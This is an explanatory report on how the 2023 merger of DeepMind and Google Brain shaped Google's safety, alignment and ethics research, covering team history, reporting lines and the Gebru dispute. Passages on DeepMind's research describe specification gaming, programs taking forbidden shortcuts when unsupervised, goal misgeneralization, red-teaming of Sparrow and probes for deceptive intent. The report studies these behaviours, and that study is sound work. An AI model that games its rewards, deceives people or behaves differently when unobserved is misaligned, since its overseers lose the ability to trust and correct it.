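# The 2023 Merger of DeepMind and Google Brain and Its Effect on Safety Research

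## The 2023 merger and how it can serve as a test

Google DeepMind is the part of Google that builds Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models and the assistant app that runs on them. Google created it in April 2023 by joining two research groups, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California. For years before the merger, DeepMind had employed researchers to study the long-term dangers of AI, and its leaders had sought more independence from Google. After the merger, the laboratory had to deliver a flagship commercial product against strong competitors. People who follow AI safety have disagreed ever since about whether the merger helped or harmed the laboratory's research on safety and ethics.

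### The two laboratories

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general AI, meaning software that could handle almost any intellectual task. Google bought the company in 2014, for a reported £400 million according to The Next Web, and ran it as a separate unit. DeepMind's best-known results had little to do with Google's business. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Alba and Love reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (2023) that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in the company's products.

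Google Brain began in 2011 as a project of the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng. Its members wrote TensorFlow, free software for building neural networks, and helped invent the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and most later chatbots. Google used Brain's methods in Google Translate, photo search and Gmail. Even so, Dean ran Google's AI research much like a university department and let researchers' interests shape it, according to a Washington Post report of May 2023, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. DeepMind's leaders directed its research towards a single goal. The two groups were colleagues but also competed with each other.

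### From ChatGPT to the merger

OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google earned more than 80% of its revenue from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly threatened that income. In December, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to their report, which drew on a memo and an audio recording, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of many groups, and the company had reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Pichai later said that someone else had used the phrase "code red", but did not deny that there had been one (Fortune, 2023).

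Other changes came before the merger was announced. At a meeting in February 2023, Dean told Google's research division to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products, according to two people with knowledge of the meeting who spoke to the Post anonymously. The same month, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said it would move DeepMind in its accounts from "Other Bets", the category for its long-shot ventures, to corporate costs, because other parts of the business were using DeepMind's technology.

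The two laboratories had also begun to build a model together. Analytics India Magazine, relaying a story in The Information, described a joint project called Gemini under Dean's leadership, and SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023) dates the first reports of a joint model to March. Dean later explained the reasoning in an interview that appears in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Each laboratory was developing its own large models, and he came to think it "silly to fragment our efforts and our compute" (computing power). The name Gemini, Latin for twins, refers to the two laboratories. Hassabis gave much the same account in February 2026, saying that even Google lacked the computing power for two attempts at the world's most capable models (Lichtenberg, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders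 Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, 2026). Both men had reason to present the merger as sensible, but their explanation fits the dates. It also matters for safety research, because a company that is short of chips for its main model has to decide how many to spare for other work, including safety experiments.

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023. *Google DeepMind*, published by Pichai and Hassabis, opens with a message to staff in which Pichai wrote that combining the groups would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and would help Google build "more capable systems more safely and responsibly". Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit. Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, the division that Brain was leaving, and reported to Pichai. Two people told Alba and Love that the new post took Dean out of management and that Dean would no longer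 oversee large teams. James Manyika, the senior vice president for technology and society, took over Google Research, which kept its "responsible AI" group outside the merged laboratory.

Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that building general AI "safely and responsibly" required "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making. As part of these changes, Eli Collins joined the leadership as vice president of product, and Brain's Zoubin Ghahramani joined the research leadership under DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was also to lead a new Scientific Board overseeing the direction of research. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis named a safety team, a head of safety or a safety budget. This is weak evidence of neglect, since short staff memos rarely list teams that continue unchanged. Still, they announced specific organizational changes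 to support speed but made only a general commitment to safety.

Dean's first assignment under the new arrangement was "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models", which handle images, sound and other data as well as text. These were the Gemini models. Google launched the first of them in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger, and Liedtke and O'Brien (2023) reported that the two smaller versions went immediately into the Bard chatbot and the Pixel 8 Pro phone. The laboratory, which had earlier built Go-playing programs, was now supplying models for Google's consumer products. Hassabis called it the company's "engine room" in the 2026 interview. He led it until August of that year, when Kavukcuoglu took charge in the reshuffle that Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) describes.

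### Four kinds of work that share the word "safety"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. AGI safety research is technical work on preventing severe harm from future, highly capable AI systems. It includes alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The main team doing this research at Google DeepMind is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes it as the main group there working directly on technical approaches to existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its prospects. For example, the team studies whether people can detect a model's bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before answering.

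Present-day safety work uses training, filtering and testing to keep current Gemini models from producing harmful or policy-breaking output. Google would need this work even if nobody there worried about AGI, because a chatbot that abuses its users or explains how to make a weapon is a bad product.

Responsibility teams assess the risks and social effects of models and review launches. They are separate from both the alignment researchers and Google's company-wide Trust and Safety staff. In February 2026, Helen King was vice president of Responsibility at Google DeepMind and Laurie Richardson was vice president of Trust & Safety at Google, and they jointly signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. Ethics research, which engineers don't need in order to ship a model, uses philosophy and social science to study how AI should behave, how people should use it and who should govern it.

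The labels matter because a gain in one kind of work can hide a loss in another. If Google hired a hundred people to filter Gemini's answers and let ten alignment researchers go, it could truthfully report that its safety staff had grown. A headline can also make alignment research seem more affected than it was. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) is about a responsibility team of roughly 90 people, but a hurried reader might conclude that the alignment researchers had moved.

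Some work is relevant both to current products and to the risks of future AI systems. Researchers on the AGI Safety and Alignment Team worked on probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. Shah and Farquhar report that the team helped build probes into Gemini's defences against misuse. The same technique might one day expose a deceptive AI system.

### Two predictions

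Many people who worried about AI risk expected the merger to do harm. On the day of the announcement, Colbourn (2023), in *Merger of DeepMind and Google Brain*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the further acceleration "tragic news" and dismissed the repeated word "responsible" as "corporate safetywashing". Another reader listed Hassabis's uses of "faster" and "accelerate" and was unsure how much he cared about safety, but conceded that one can infer little from public-relations language. Neither had inside knowledge, but there is a reasonable argument for their alarm. Product deadlines are near, and when chips or engineers run short, a manager can say what a late model will cost the company but not what harm a missing alignment result will do. So people and computing power drift towards the product. The company also has a reason to hold back papers, because competitors read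 them, and researchers who came for open science leave. After the merger, Sifted raised a milder form of the worry, about researchers whose foundational work was further from commercial use. The expectation that the merger would harm safety research in these ways is referred to here as the diversion prediction.

The opposing view, the proximity prediction, is that safety research improves when it sits beside the people who train and release the strongest models. Researchers can then study those models from the inside, change how the company trains them and raise concerns before a launch. Shah and Farquhar give the most developed version of this view. They write that their team used to avoid Gemini's current priorities because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor analogy for future risks. They changed their approach partly because they now think current models probably resemble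 the future systems that will be able to speed up AI research substantially, so methods that align current models have a good chance of working on those systems too. Choices made in training now may also shape later models. And if progress is very fast, a near-future Gemini could itself be doing the research, in which case that model needs to be aligned. Shah and Farquhar are explaining their own team's change of course from inside the company, and their conclusion is convenient for an employer that wants help with Gemini, which is a reason to check the argument against what happened but not to dismiss it.

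Much of the disagreement depends on how closely today's models resemble future, dangerous ones. If the resemblance is close, an alignment researcher who spends a year on Gemini's training is doing AGI safety research with better equipment. If it isn't, the researcher has moved to present-day safety work, even if they are still called an alignment researcher.

The table sets out what one would expect to observe under each prediction.

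| Indicator | If product work drains safety research | If closeness to products strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the organization | Safety and responsibility teams move further from the top, or under managers who answer for products or lobbying | Their leaders keep a direct line to the people who approve launches |
| Staff | Numbers fall, or grow more slowly than the laboratory; experienced researchers leave or switch to product work | Numbers keep pace with the laboratory; experienced researchers stay |
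| Research agenda | The needs of the next release displace long-term problems | Long-term problems remain, and researchers study them on frontier models |
| Publications | Papers become fewer or later, above all those that embarrass Gemini or help rivals | Papers continue, including ones on Gemini's own faults |
| Release decisions | Launch dates hold whatever the tests find; safety reports come late or thin | Test results delay or change some launches; reports come out with the models |
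| Limits on use | Google loosens its limits when customers or competitors press | Google keeps its limits, and staff expertise makes them more precise |

Several of these observations are less decisive than they look. A transfer of alignment researchers to Gemini fits both columns, and telling which one it supports requires knowing what the researchers did there and whether their work changed the model or its launch. Fewer papers might mean censorship, or they might mean that researchers were building defences for production. Shah and Farquhar say that their team leaves most of its work on mitigations unpublished. Limits on use depend far more on executives and customers than on any research group, so a broken limit is better evidence of how much influence ethics researchers have than of how good the alignment work is.

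Both predictions can also hold, for different kinds of work, and a single verdict on "safety" would hide this. Product pressure would favour work the product needs, so present-day safety work might grow quickly, AGI safety research might grow where it found uses in Gemini, and ethics research might shrink.

### Why the comparison is weak

Economists call it a natural experiment when an outside event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar group, so that the second group shows what would have happened anyway. The merger falls well short of that because there is no second DeepMind that stayed separate.

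The largest difficulty in using the merger as a test is separating its effects from those of ChatGPT. The reassignment of Trust and Safety staff, the hold on research papers, the joint Gemini project and the launch of Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, all came before the merger in April 2023. The Washington Post cites a Bloomberg report that Google accepted lower scores on some tests for experimental AI products like Bard. In January 2023 the Post reported, from interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta, that ChatGPT was pushing both companies to move faster and perhaps to set safety concerns aside. Meta had no comparable merger, so the merger is a poor explanation for changes that both companies made in the same way.

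The merger may still have mattered. The useful comparison is with a DeepMind that had remained a separate unit after ChatGPT. Most of the early changes just listed took place in Google proper, and the merger may have been how alarm at Google spread to the London researchers. But DeepMind had already joined the Gemini project, so it is hard to say how much of that alarm it would have escaped by staying separate.

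Growth in the field also makes the merger's effect harder to measure. AI models became far more capable after 2023, and safety research expanded across the industry, so even a neglected team might be larger in 2026 than in 2022. The share of staff working on safety is more informative than the total, but the merger itself changed that share. Suppose that 30 people in a laboratory of 1,000 work on AGI safety, and the laboratory merges with another 1,000 people, none of whom do. The share falls from 3% to 1.5%, even though the same 30 people still work on safety.

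The teams also kept changing. In August 2024 Dragan wrote that the main group on existential risk had "evolved" into one with two parts, AGI alignment and Frontier Safety. Frontier Safety covers the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published protocol for detecting dangerous capabilities in its strongest models and deciding on safeguards. At the time, much of that work took place inside the group. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar write, it had spread across "a huge number of teams across Google". Counting only the original group would leave out the people on those teams, while counting everyone involved would include many who may spend only a small part of their time on safety. Google also added more teams to Google DeepMind, as Neowin reported, and the responsibility team later moved out.

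The integration also continued after 2023. In August 2026, three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously to Nolan (2026) for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, said Google was still gradually absorbing the laboratory. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. If the engineers are right, measurements from 2024 and 2026 reflect different degrees of integration with Google, and averaging over the whole period would hide that difference.

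A trend in staffing or publications could have many causes, so it proves little by itself. A decision is better evidence if we know when it was made, who made it and what reason was given. For example, Dean's rule on publishing applied to Google's research division two months before the merger. If DeepMind's researchers came under a similar rule only after April 2023, and their managers gave Gemini's competitive position as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence that the merger had an effect than any count of papers.

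## Safety, alignment and ethics research at DeepMind before the merger

DeepMind's founders worried about dangerous AI from the start. In an interview, *The many challenges of AI safety*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby says Hassabis got to know Shane Legg at a lecture where Legg predicted that by about 2030 AI systems would be cleverer than people and might begin to threaten them. By 2022 the company had two alignment research teams, as well as groups for ethics and for strategy and governance.

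### The technical safety teams in 2022

DeepMind called its main group for this research Technical AGI Safety. In May 2022, eleven months before the merger, the leaders of two of its subteams were hiring and described what each subteam did.

The Alignment Team worked on what it called intent alignment, which meant preventing an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. A medical program fails at this if it suggests the wrong dose knowing that its designers would object, but not if it does so because it misread a chart. The Scalable Alignment Team worked on getting highly capable systems to do what people want even when people find it hard to tell what that is. Very roughly, the Alignment Team came up with approaches, and the Scalable Alignment Team tried to get the best ones to work on the strongest models available. The Alignment Team therefore ran many small projects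 at once, while the Scalable Alignment Team ran a few larger ones.

The Scalable Alignment Team started from the usual way of building an assistant, in which a developer trains a model to predict text and then adjusts it using people's ratings of its answers. Raters may miss subtle errors. The model may also reach a good answer by reasoning that nobody sees, or behave well in training and fail somewhere new. The team planned to give raters help from other AI systems, to make a model's explanations match its real reasoning, and to search for rare failures by deliberately attacking models (red-teaming). Its leaders thought none of these methods would be enough alone. Explanations that don't match the model's reasoning are rationalizations, however useful they seem to a rater. A faithful record of the reasoning could be far too long for anyone to read unaided. Even raters with good explanations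 and good help will miss failures that almost never occur in normal use.

One proposal for helping the raters was debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge and only one can win. The judge could never read every possible line of argument, but the hope is that the debaters, by looking for each other's weakest point, will steer the discussion to the issue that decides the answer.

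The Alignment Team's projects were more varied. Its members tried to explain "grokking", in which a neural network memorizes its training examples and only much later, suddenly, learns the general rule. They built interpretability tools, which help researchers use a network's internal activity to work out how it produces an answer. They also did conceptual work, such as studying what happens when AI becomes so sophisticated that people can judge only its results, not its reasoning. To start a project, a researcher had to convince a manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as the alternatives, and then find enough colleagues to join, but did not have to show that Google could use the result.

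The teams had contact with the people who built DeepMind's models. The Scalable Alignment Team worked closely with the staff who trained large language models and with the ethics and governance groups. The Alignment Team explained its ideas to other researchers and ran a two-hour workshop that drew more than 100 people. Rohin Shah, who led the Alignment Team, expected most of his impact to come from advising a laboratory, probably DeepMind, on how to align its systems. So some of the closeness to strong models that the proximity prediction attributes to the merger already existed, although these were DeepMind's own models and Google's customers did not use them.

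In 2022, a member of DeepMind's two alignment teams counted the equivalent of 20 to 25 full-time staff across them, excluding strategy and governance. That was roughly 2% of the company, which had more than a thousand employees. The group grew quickly over the following years.

Six weeks before the merger, Krakovna and Shah (2023) published *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, a set of slides giving the team's own views, which DeepMind had not officially endorsed. Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment, and Allan Dafoe led Strategy and Governance. The slides described "particularly big bets" on interpretability, on ways to help people supervise AI, and on capability evaluations, which test whether a model has abilities that could make it dangerous. Mary Phuong led the evaluations. Such tests later became central to the Frontier Safety Framework, but DeepMind was working on them before it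 had Gemini.

Krakovna and Shah also expected AGI to come from scaled-up versions of existing models, trained further on human feedback, with probably only a few more fundamental innovations. A team with this view had reason to study large language models whatever products its parent company sold. DeepMind's alignment research had therefore begun to move towards chatbots before the merger, and some of that shift would probably have continued without it.

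### Four results and their distance from products

In 2017 Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of eight simple video games for testing learning programs. In each game the program learns to maximize a reward it can see, while the researchers keep a second score that measures whether it behaved as they intended. In one game a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The visible reward counts only speed and reaching the goal, so it favors the quickest route. Another game tests whether the program takes a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is present to punish it. The researchers tried two leading learning algorithms of the time, and neither solved the games satisfactorily. Fortune presented DeepMind's research as an attempt to find out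 whether AIs can learn to cheat (Meyer 2017, *Alphabet’s DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break*). The games could reveal unsafe behavior but did not show how to prevent it. They had no connection to anything Google sold, and how far results from such tiny worlds carry over to large models was open to doubt.

Specification gaming occurs when a system satisfies its literal instructions but defeats their purpose. Krakovna, Uesato, Mikulik and colleagues described about 60 cases from across the field in *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* (2020). In one, DeepMind researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, so the arm flipped the red block over. The collection was evidence that the problem occurs in many kinds of system and that designers' mistakes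 are easy to see only afterwards. It couldn't show how often the problem occurs, because people collected the striking cases.

DeepMind's researchers later distinguished this from a different fault, in which the reward is correct but the system still learns the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside an expert that knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and collected penalties, although it could see the penalties. A better reward would not have fixed this, because the reward already penalised the wrong order. In their slides, Krakovna and Shah treated a mixture of the two faults as the most likely technical source of catastrophe.

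Reward modeling learns a reward from human judgments so that no one has to write it by hand. Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first program. With about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a reward formula.

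*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by a DeepMind group led by Jan Leike, set out a research programme based on reward modeling. It addressed tasks too hard for a person to judge alone. If a user wants an AI system to write a novel, for example, other AI systems trained on easier tasks could summarize the plot or check the prose to help the user give good feedback. The paper covered only the alignment of one system with one user, and a reader objected that this left out the problem of people who judge badly or need protection from bad influence. DeepMind's ethics researchers took up the question of whose wishes a system should follow.

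DeepMind did none of this work for a product, but training on human preferences became one of the main methods used to build OpenAI's ChatGPT. Leike had moved to OpenAI in early 2021 and worked on the model that preceded it. This supports the proximity prediction in one respect, because Google owned a laboratory that had helped invent a useful alignment technique, yet the technique reached the public sooner through a competitor that was trying to ship a chatbot.

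Sparrow, a dialogue agent DeepMind described in September 2022, came closest to being a product. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, by Glaese, McAleese, Trębacz and colleagues, explains how it was trained. The researchers started with Chinchilla, one of DeepMind's large language models, and wrote 23 rules for it, such as not to make threats and not to claim to be a person. Some participants chose the best of several answers, while others tried to trick the model into breaking a particular rule. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement, so an answer could score well for helpfulness but badly for breaking a rule. Sparrow could also search Google and quote what it found.

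On factual questions, raters judged that Sparrow gave a plausible answer and supported it with evidence 78% of the time. Participants who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, about a third of the rate for the original model. An 8% failure rate would be high for a service with millions of users, and the researchers found that Sparrow could still show social biases while following its rules. DeepMind called it a proof of concept. ChatGPT came out two months later, and in January 2023 Hassabis told Time magazine that DeepMind might offer Sparrow in a "private beta" that year. Google instead released Bard, built on a different model, and Sparrow never became a public product. DeepMind's alignment researchers had therefore already worked on a chatbot before 2023, though competition had never forced the company to launch one by a particular date.

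### The ethics board and the campaign for independence

DeepMind's founders sought non-financial conditions when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Mallaby says that these conditions ruled out military use of the technology and required an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership. Google's later defence work would test the promise on military use.

The fullest description of DeepMind's Ethics Board comes from Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in 1843, The Economist's magazine. A person familiar with DeepMind's sale to Google told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior barristers in London. The agreement put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the company might create it, under the board's control and prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. Another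 anonymous source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement and never published the board members' names.

Even if these sources were right about every clause, the agreement covered AGI, which nobody had built. It gave the board no evident authority over ordinary research papers or chatbots. Someone would also have to decide when a system was powerful enough to count as AGI, and that decision might well fall to the people with the most to lose from it. The April 2023 merger announcements did not mention the board.

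In October 2017, DeepMind set up a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, to study the effects of AI and fund outside research. Its unpaid advisers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey, who took over Google Research in 2023. The unit could publish and advise, but it had no power to stop a project.

DeepMind researchers did substantial work on ethics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that because people disagree deeply about morality, the task is to find principles for AI that they could still accept as fair. Weidinger, Mellor, Rauh and colleagues examined 21 risks from language models in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), including discrimination, leaks of private information and environmental damage. DeepMind released that paper together with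 its account of Gopher, a large language model it had built. The alignment researchers drew on this work, and one of their leaders wanted the technical and governance teams to design their mechanisms together.

DeepMind referred decisions about individual projects to an internal Institutional Review Committee of senior staff. The committee considered, for example, how to release AlphaFold's protein predictions, and DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before releasing them. This process had some effect on the release, but the committee's members worked for DeepMind, and the company could change the committee's powers at any time.

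DeepMind let outsiders inspect its work on a continuing basis only in health care. Suleyman started DeepMind Health in 2016 to build Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the app used hospital records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of figures from British health care and technology. The panel published annual reports, but it did not prevent a serious failure at the outset. In 2017 Britain's information commissioner found that a partner hospital had broken the law in handling patients' data. In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join it. By April 2019 Google was disbanding the panel, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

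Four and a half years before the 2023 merger, a DeepMind team with a usable product moved into Google in a smaller merger, and the outside panel that oversaw the team soon ceased to exist. This single case doesn't establish a pattern, and the panel, which DeepMind had appointed for one of its own units, arguably had no purpose once that unit was gone. Still, Google created no equally independent replacement that was visible to the public.

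In the same month, Google cancelled an outside council for all its AI work. The council's eight members were to meet four times during 2019 to discuss questions that included military uses of AI and help for authoritarian governments. Piper (2019) reported for Vox, in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, that the council collapsed over the choice of members after barely more than a week.

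DeepMind's leaders wanted a stronger guarantee than a committee. Mallaby describes a secret campaign called Project Mario, in which Hassabis pressed Google's leadership between 2016 and 2019 for an independent board to oversee safety. The campaign casts doubt on whether the Ethics Board promised in 2014 was doing its job, since Hassabis would otherwise have had little reason to ask for another board.

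The options in DeepMind's negotiations for more autonomy included a partial spinout from Google and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Google ended the talks in April 2021, two years before the merger, as The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* also recounts. Singh wrote that a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's ethics from then on. The founders had asked in 2014 for oversight separate from Google's leadership.

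### Google Brain and the Ethical AI team

Google Brain also contributed to early AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt et al., 2016) had six authors, three of whom, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, worked at Brain. The paper divided a subject that many engineers regarded as science fiction into five research problems, using a cleaning robot as the running example. Two of the problems were how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and how to stop it from covering up a mess so that it no longer sees any dirt to clean. The others were supervising a system when human attention is scarce, letting it explore without doing damage, and keeping it reliable in surroundings unlike those it was trained in. Several of DeepMind's gridworlds were tests of these problems.

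Brain didn't build a large alignment programme on that beginning. Amodei left for OpenAI the same year, Olah followed, and in 2021 both helped to found Anthropic. Brain's researchers continued to publish on interpretability and on inputs that fool neural networks. But when Krakovna and Shah posted their slides in March 2023, one reader listed Google Brain among the laboratories that still needed to publish an alignment plan. The merger therefore didn't bring DeepMind's safety teams a comparable group from Brain.

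Google's best-known dispute over ethics research involved the Ethical AI team in Google Research, which was close to Brain and led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that large language models use a great deal of energy and absorb prejudice from text that nobody has properly examined, and that their fluency misleads readers into believing the models understand what they write. A Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions, including being told who had objected, and said that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. In December 2020 Google announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says that Google fired her.

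Jeff Dean told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and had reached the reviewers only a day before its deadline. Gebru's supporters replied that Google did not usually enforce such rules, and thousands of employees signed a protest. Later that month, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. This suggests that the dispute involved more than a late submission.

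Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She had been searching her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google accused her of moving confidential files out of its systems. The two sides dispute the motives for both departures, but within three months Google had lost both leaders of a team whose research had criticized a technology already used in its search engine.

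The Ethical AI team was not part of DeepMind, so the affair is weak evidence of how DeepMind treated its own researchers. It does show how the parent company behaved when research reflected badly on an important technology. After April 2023, DeepMind's researchers worked on that technology, and the parent company supervised them much more closely.

### Was there a golden age?

Until shortly before the merger, Sifted reported, DeepMind operated largely independently and gave its staff freedom for exploratory research, including on safety. Hodson also found in 2019 that Google had not interfered much. DeepMind's alignment researchers chose projects by their effect on existential risk, and could say publicly that their employer's goal might end in disaster. Eight of them did so in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which records, without attributing individual answers,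 how far they agreed with a list of reasons to expect AGI to destroy humanity. In their slides, Krakovna and Shah accept several of those reasons, including that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations better than its alignment does, but reject the claim that AI developers can't cooperate to slow down.

DeepMind also published Weidinger and colleagues' catalogue of the harms of language models, a year after Google had tried to stop Gebru's paper on some of the same topics. DeepMind looks better in this comparison, but it had no chatbot or search engine of its own to defend. Research on future catastrophes was even easier to tolerate, because in 2022 it did not make any product look bad or help competitors in any way that managers noticed at the time.

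In 2019, some DeepMind researchers complained to Hodson that they had to get through layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. The reason given was that talk of AGI might frighten the public. Because this review process predated the merger, the mere existence of one after 2023 cannot be attributed to the merger.

DeepMind also felt financial pressure to look useful to Google, long before Google asked it for a flagship model. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. Alphabet could easily afford this, but its finance chief, Ruth Porat, had already reined in other loss-making ventures, and AI researchers privately wondered whether DeepMind would be next. DeepMind publicized uses of its work inside Google, such as a claimed 40% cut in energy use for cooling data centres, and some insiders told Hodson that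 it exaggerated them.

Much of the researchers' protection was informal. Hodson pointed to the loyalty of staff who might leave for Facebook or Apple if Google pushed Hassabis aside, the good publicity from AlphaGo and later successes, and the sympathy of Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive. These had some effect, since Google funded the laboratory for years and mostly left it alone, but they did not bind Google. Page stepped down in December 2019, Pichai took over Alphabet, and Google ended the independence talks sixteen months later.

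A fair baseline is therefore a small alignment group with unusual freedom, a productive ethics group without a veto, and no outside body able to overrule Google. Google had already refused to give DeepMind independence, but the merger could still take away the alignment group's freedom. That freedom depended partly on alignment research having little commercial value, which changed five months before the merger with the release of ChatGPT, trained using a method that DeepMind's safety researchers had helped to invent.

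## Where the safety and responsibility teams were placed, 2023 to 2026

Google reorganized its safety and responsibility teams several times after the merger. In 2024 it moved responsible-AI researchers into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building Gemini. In August 2026 it changed the laboratory's leadership, and later that month news broke that it would move about 90 responsibility staff into the division that handles lobbying. That transfer did not include the technical alignment researchers, who are a separate group.

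### Why reporting lines matter

Testers who work alongside Gemini's developers can hear about a new model long before its release and ask to try it, while testers in another division may have to wait until someone sends it to them. This delay matters because problems are easier to fix early. If testers find that a half-trained model can give too much information about nerve agents, the developers can still change its training data. In the final week before launch, the company would have to choose between adding a filter in a hurry and missing its launch date.

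Reporting lines also affect who can object to a launch. According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind approves model releases, while applications built on those models go through other reviews across Google. *Responsibility & Safety*, a Google DeepMind web page from before the change of leadership, lists two internal councils at the laboratory. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president of Responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which assessed research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles. Shane Legg led an AGI Safety Council concerned with extreme risks from future systems. At a higher level, an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members made recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities.

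Only the Launch Review forum had a stated power to approve a model. The Responsibility and Safety Council advised research and product teams, and the AGI Futures Council advised management and the board. Google did not list the forum's members or say whether a safety specialist could stop a release alone. An employee who wanted to stop a release would presumably have to persuade the forum's members, which is easier for someone who already works with them.

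A Google DeepMind job advertisement for an "emerging impacts manager" gives some idea of how evidence reached the Responsibility and Safety Council. The manager would work with technical and operational teams on the possible consequences of their research, assess how safely models performed, and share the analysis with the council. The council could read the analysis wherever the manager worked, but the manager would depend on what the technical teams were willing to explain, and an outsider can easily fail to ask the right question.

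Placement also affects a team's budget, because the division that pays for its salaries and computing power can cut them. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something at Google is underperforming, the usual solution is a huge reorganization and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". A safety team inside the laboratory competes with Gemini for chips, but it is close to a large supply of them. A team in a policy division is safer from that competition, though it may have to ask another division for computing power whenever it runs a large experiment.

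Distance from the developers can be an advantage for safety testers. Companies don't usually let auditors report to the manager whose accounts they check, and a tester whose boss also needs the model to ship has a similar conflict of interest. Ideally, testers would have early access to models and a boss who isn't responsible for the launch date. Google's moves changed both, sometimes improving one while worsening the other.

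| Date | Staff | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Responsible Innovation, a governance team | A team of its own in Google | Split up, with part of it probably going to Trust and Safety |
| Early 2024 | AI Safety and Alignment, a new organization | Existing and new teams | Google DeepMind |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| October 2024 | Gemini app team | Elsewhere in Google | Google DeepMind |
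| By August 2026 | Gemini developer teams | Elsewhere in Google | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 (planned) | About 90 responsibility staff | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |

### Splitting up Responsible Innovation

Because Google Research kept its responsible-AI group after the merger, its specialists in the social harms of AI worked in a different division from the people training Google's main model. According to Fortune (2023), which cited Bloomberg, some employees were already unhappy and said that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

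A year before the merger, *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022) described Google's two main groups for this work. Marian Croak led the Center for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, a technical research team that studied the problems. Jen Gennai led Responsible Innovation, an operations and governance team that ran the process meant to make other employees take account of those problems. The two teams had more than 200 people in total and often worked together, helping engineers, designers and product managers put Google's AI Principles into practice. Jana worked for Responsible Innovation and presented it favourably, but the division of labour is clear enough.

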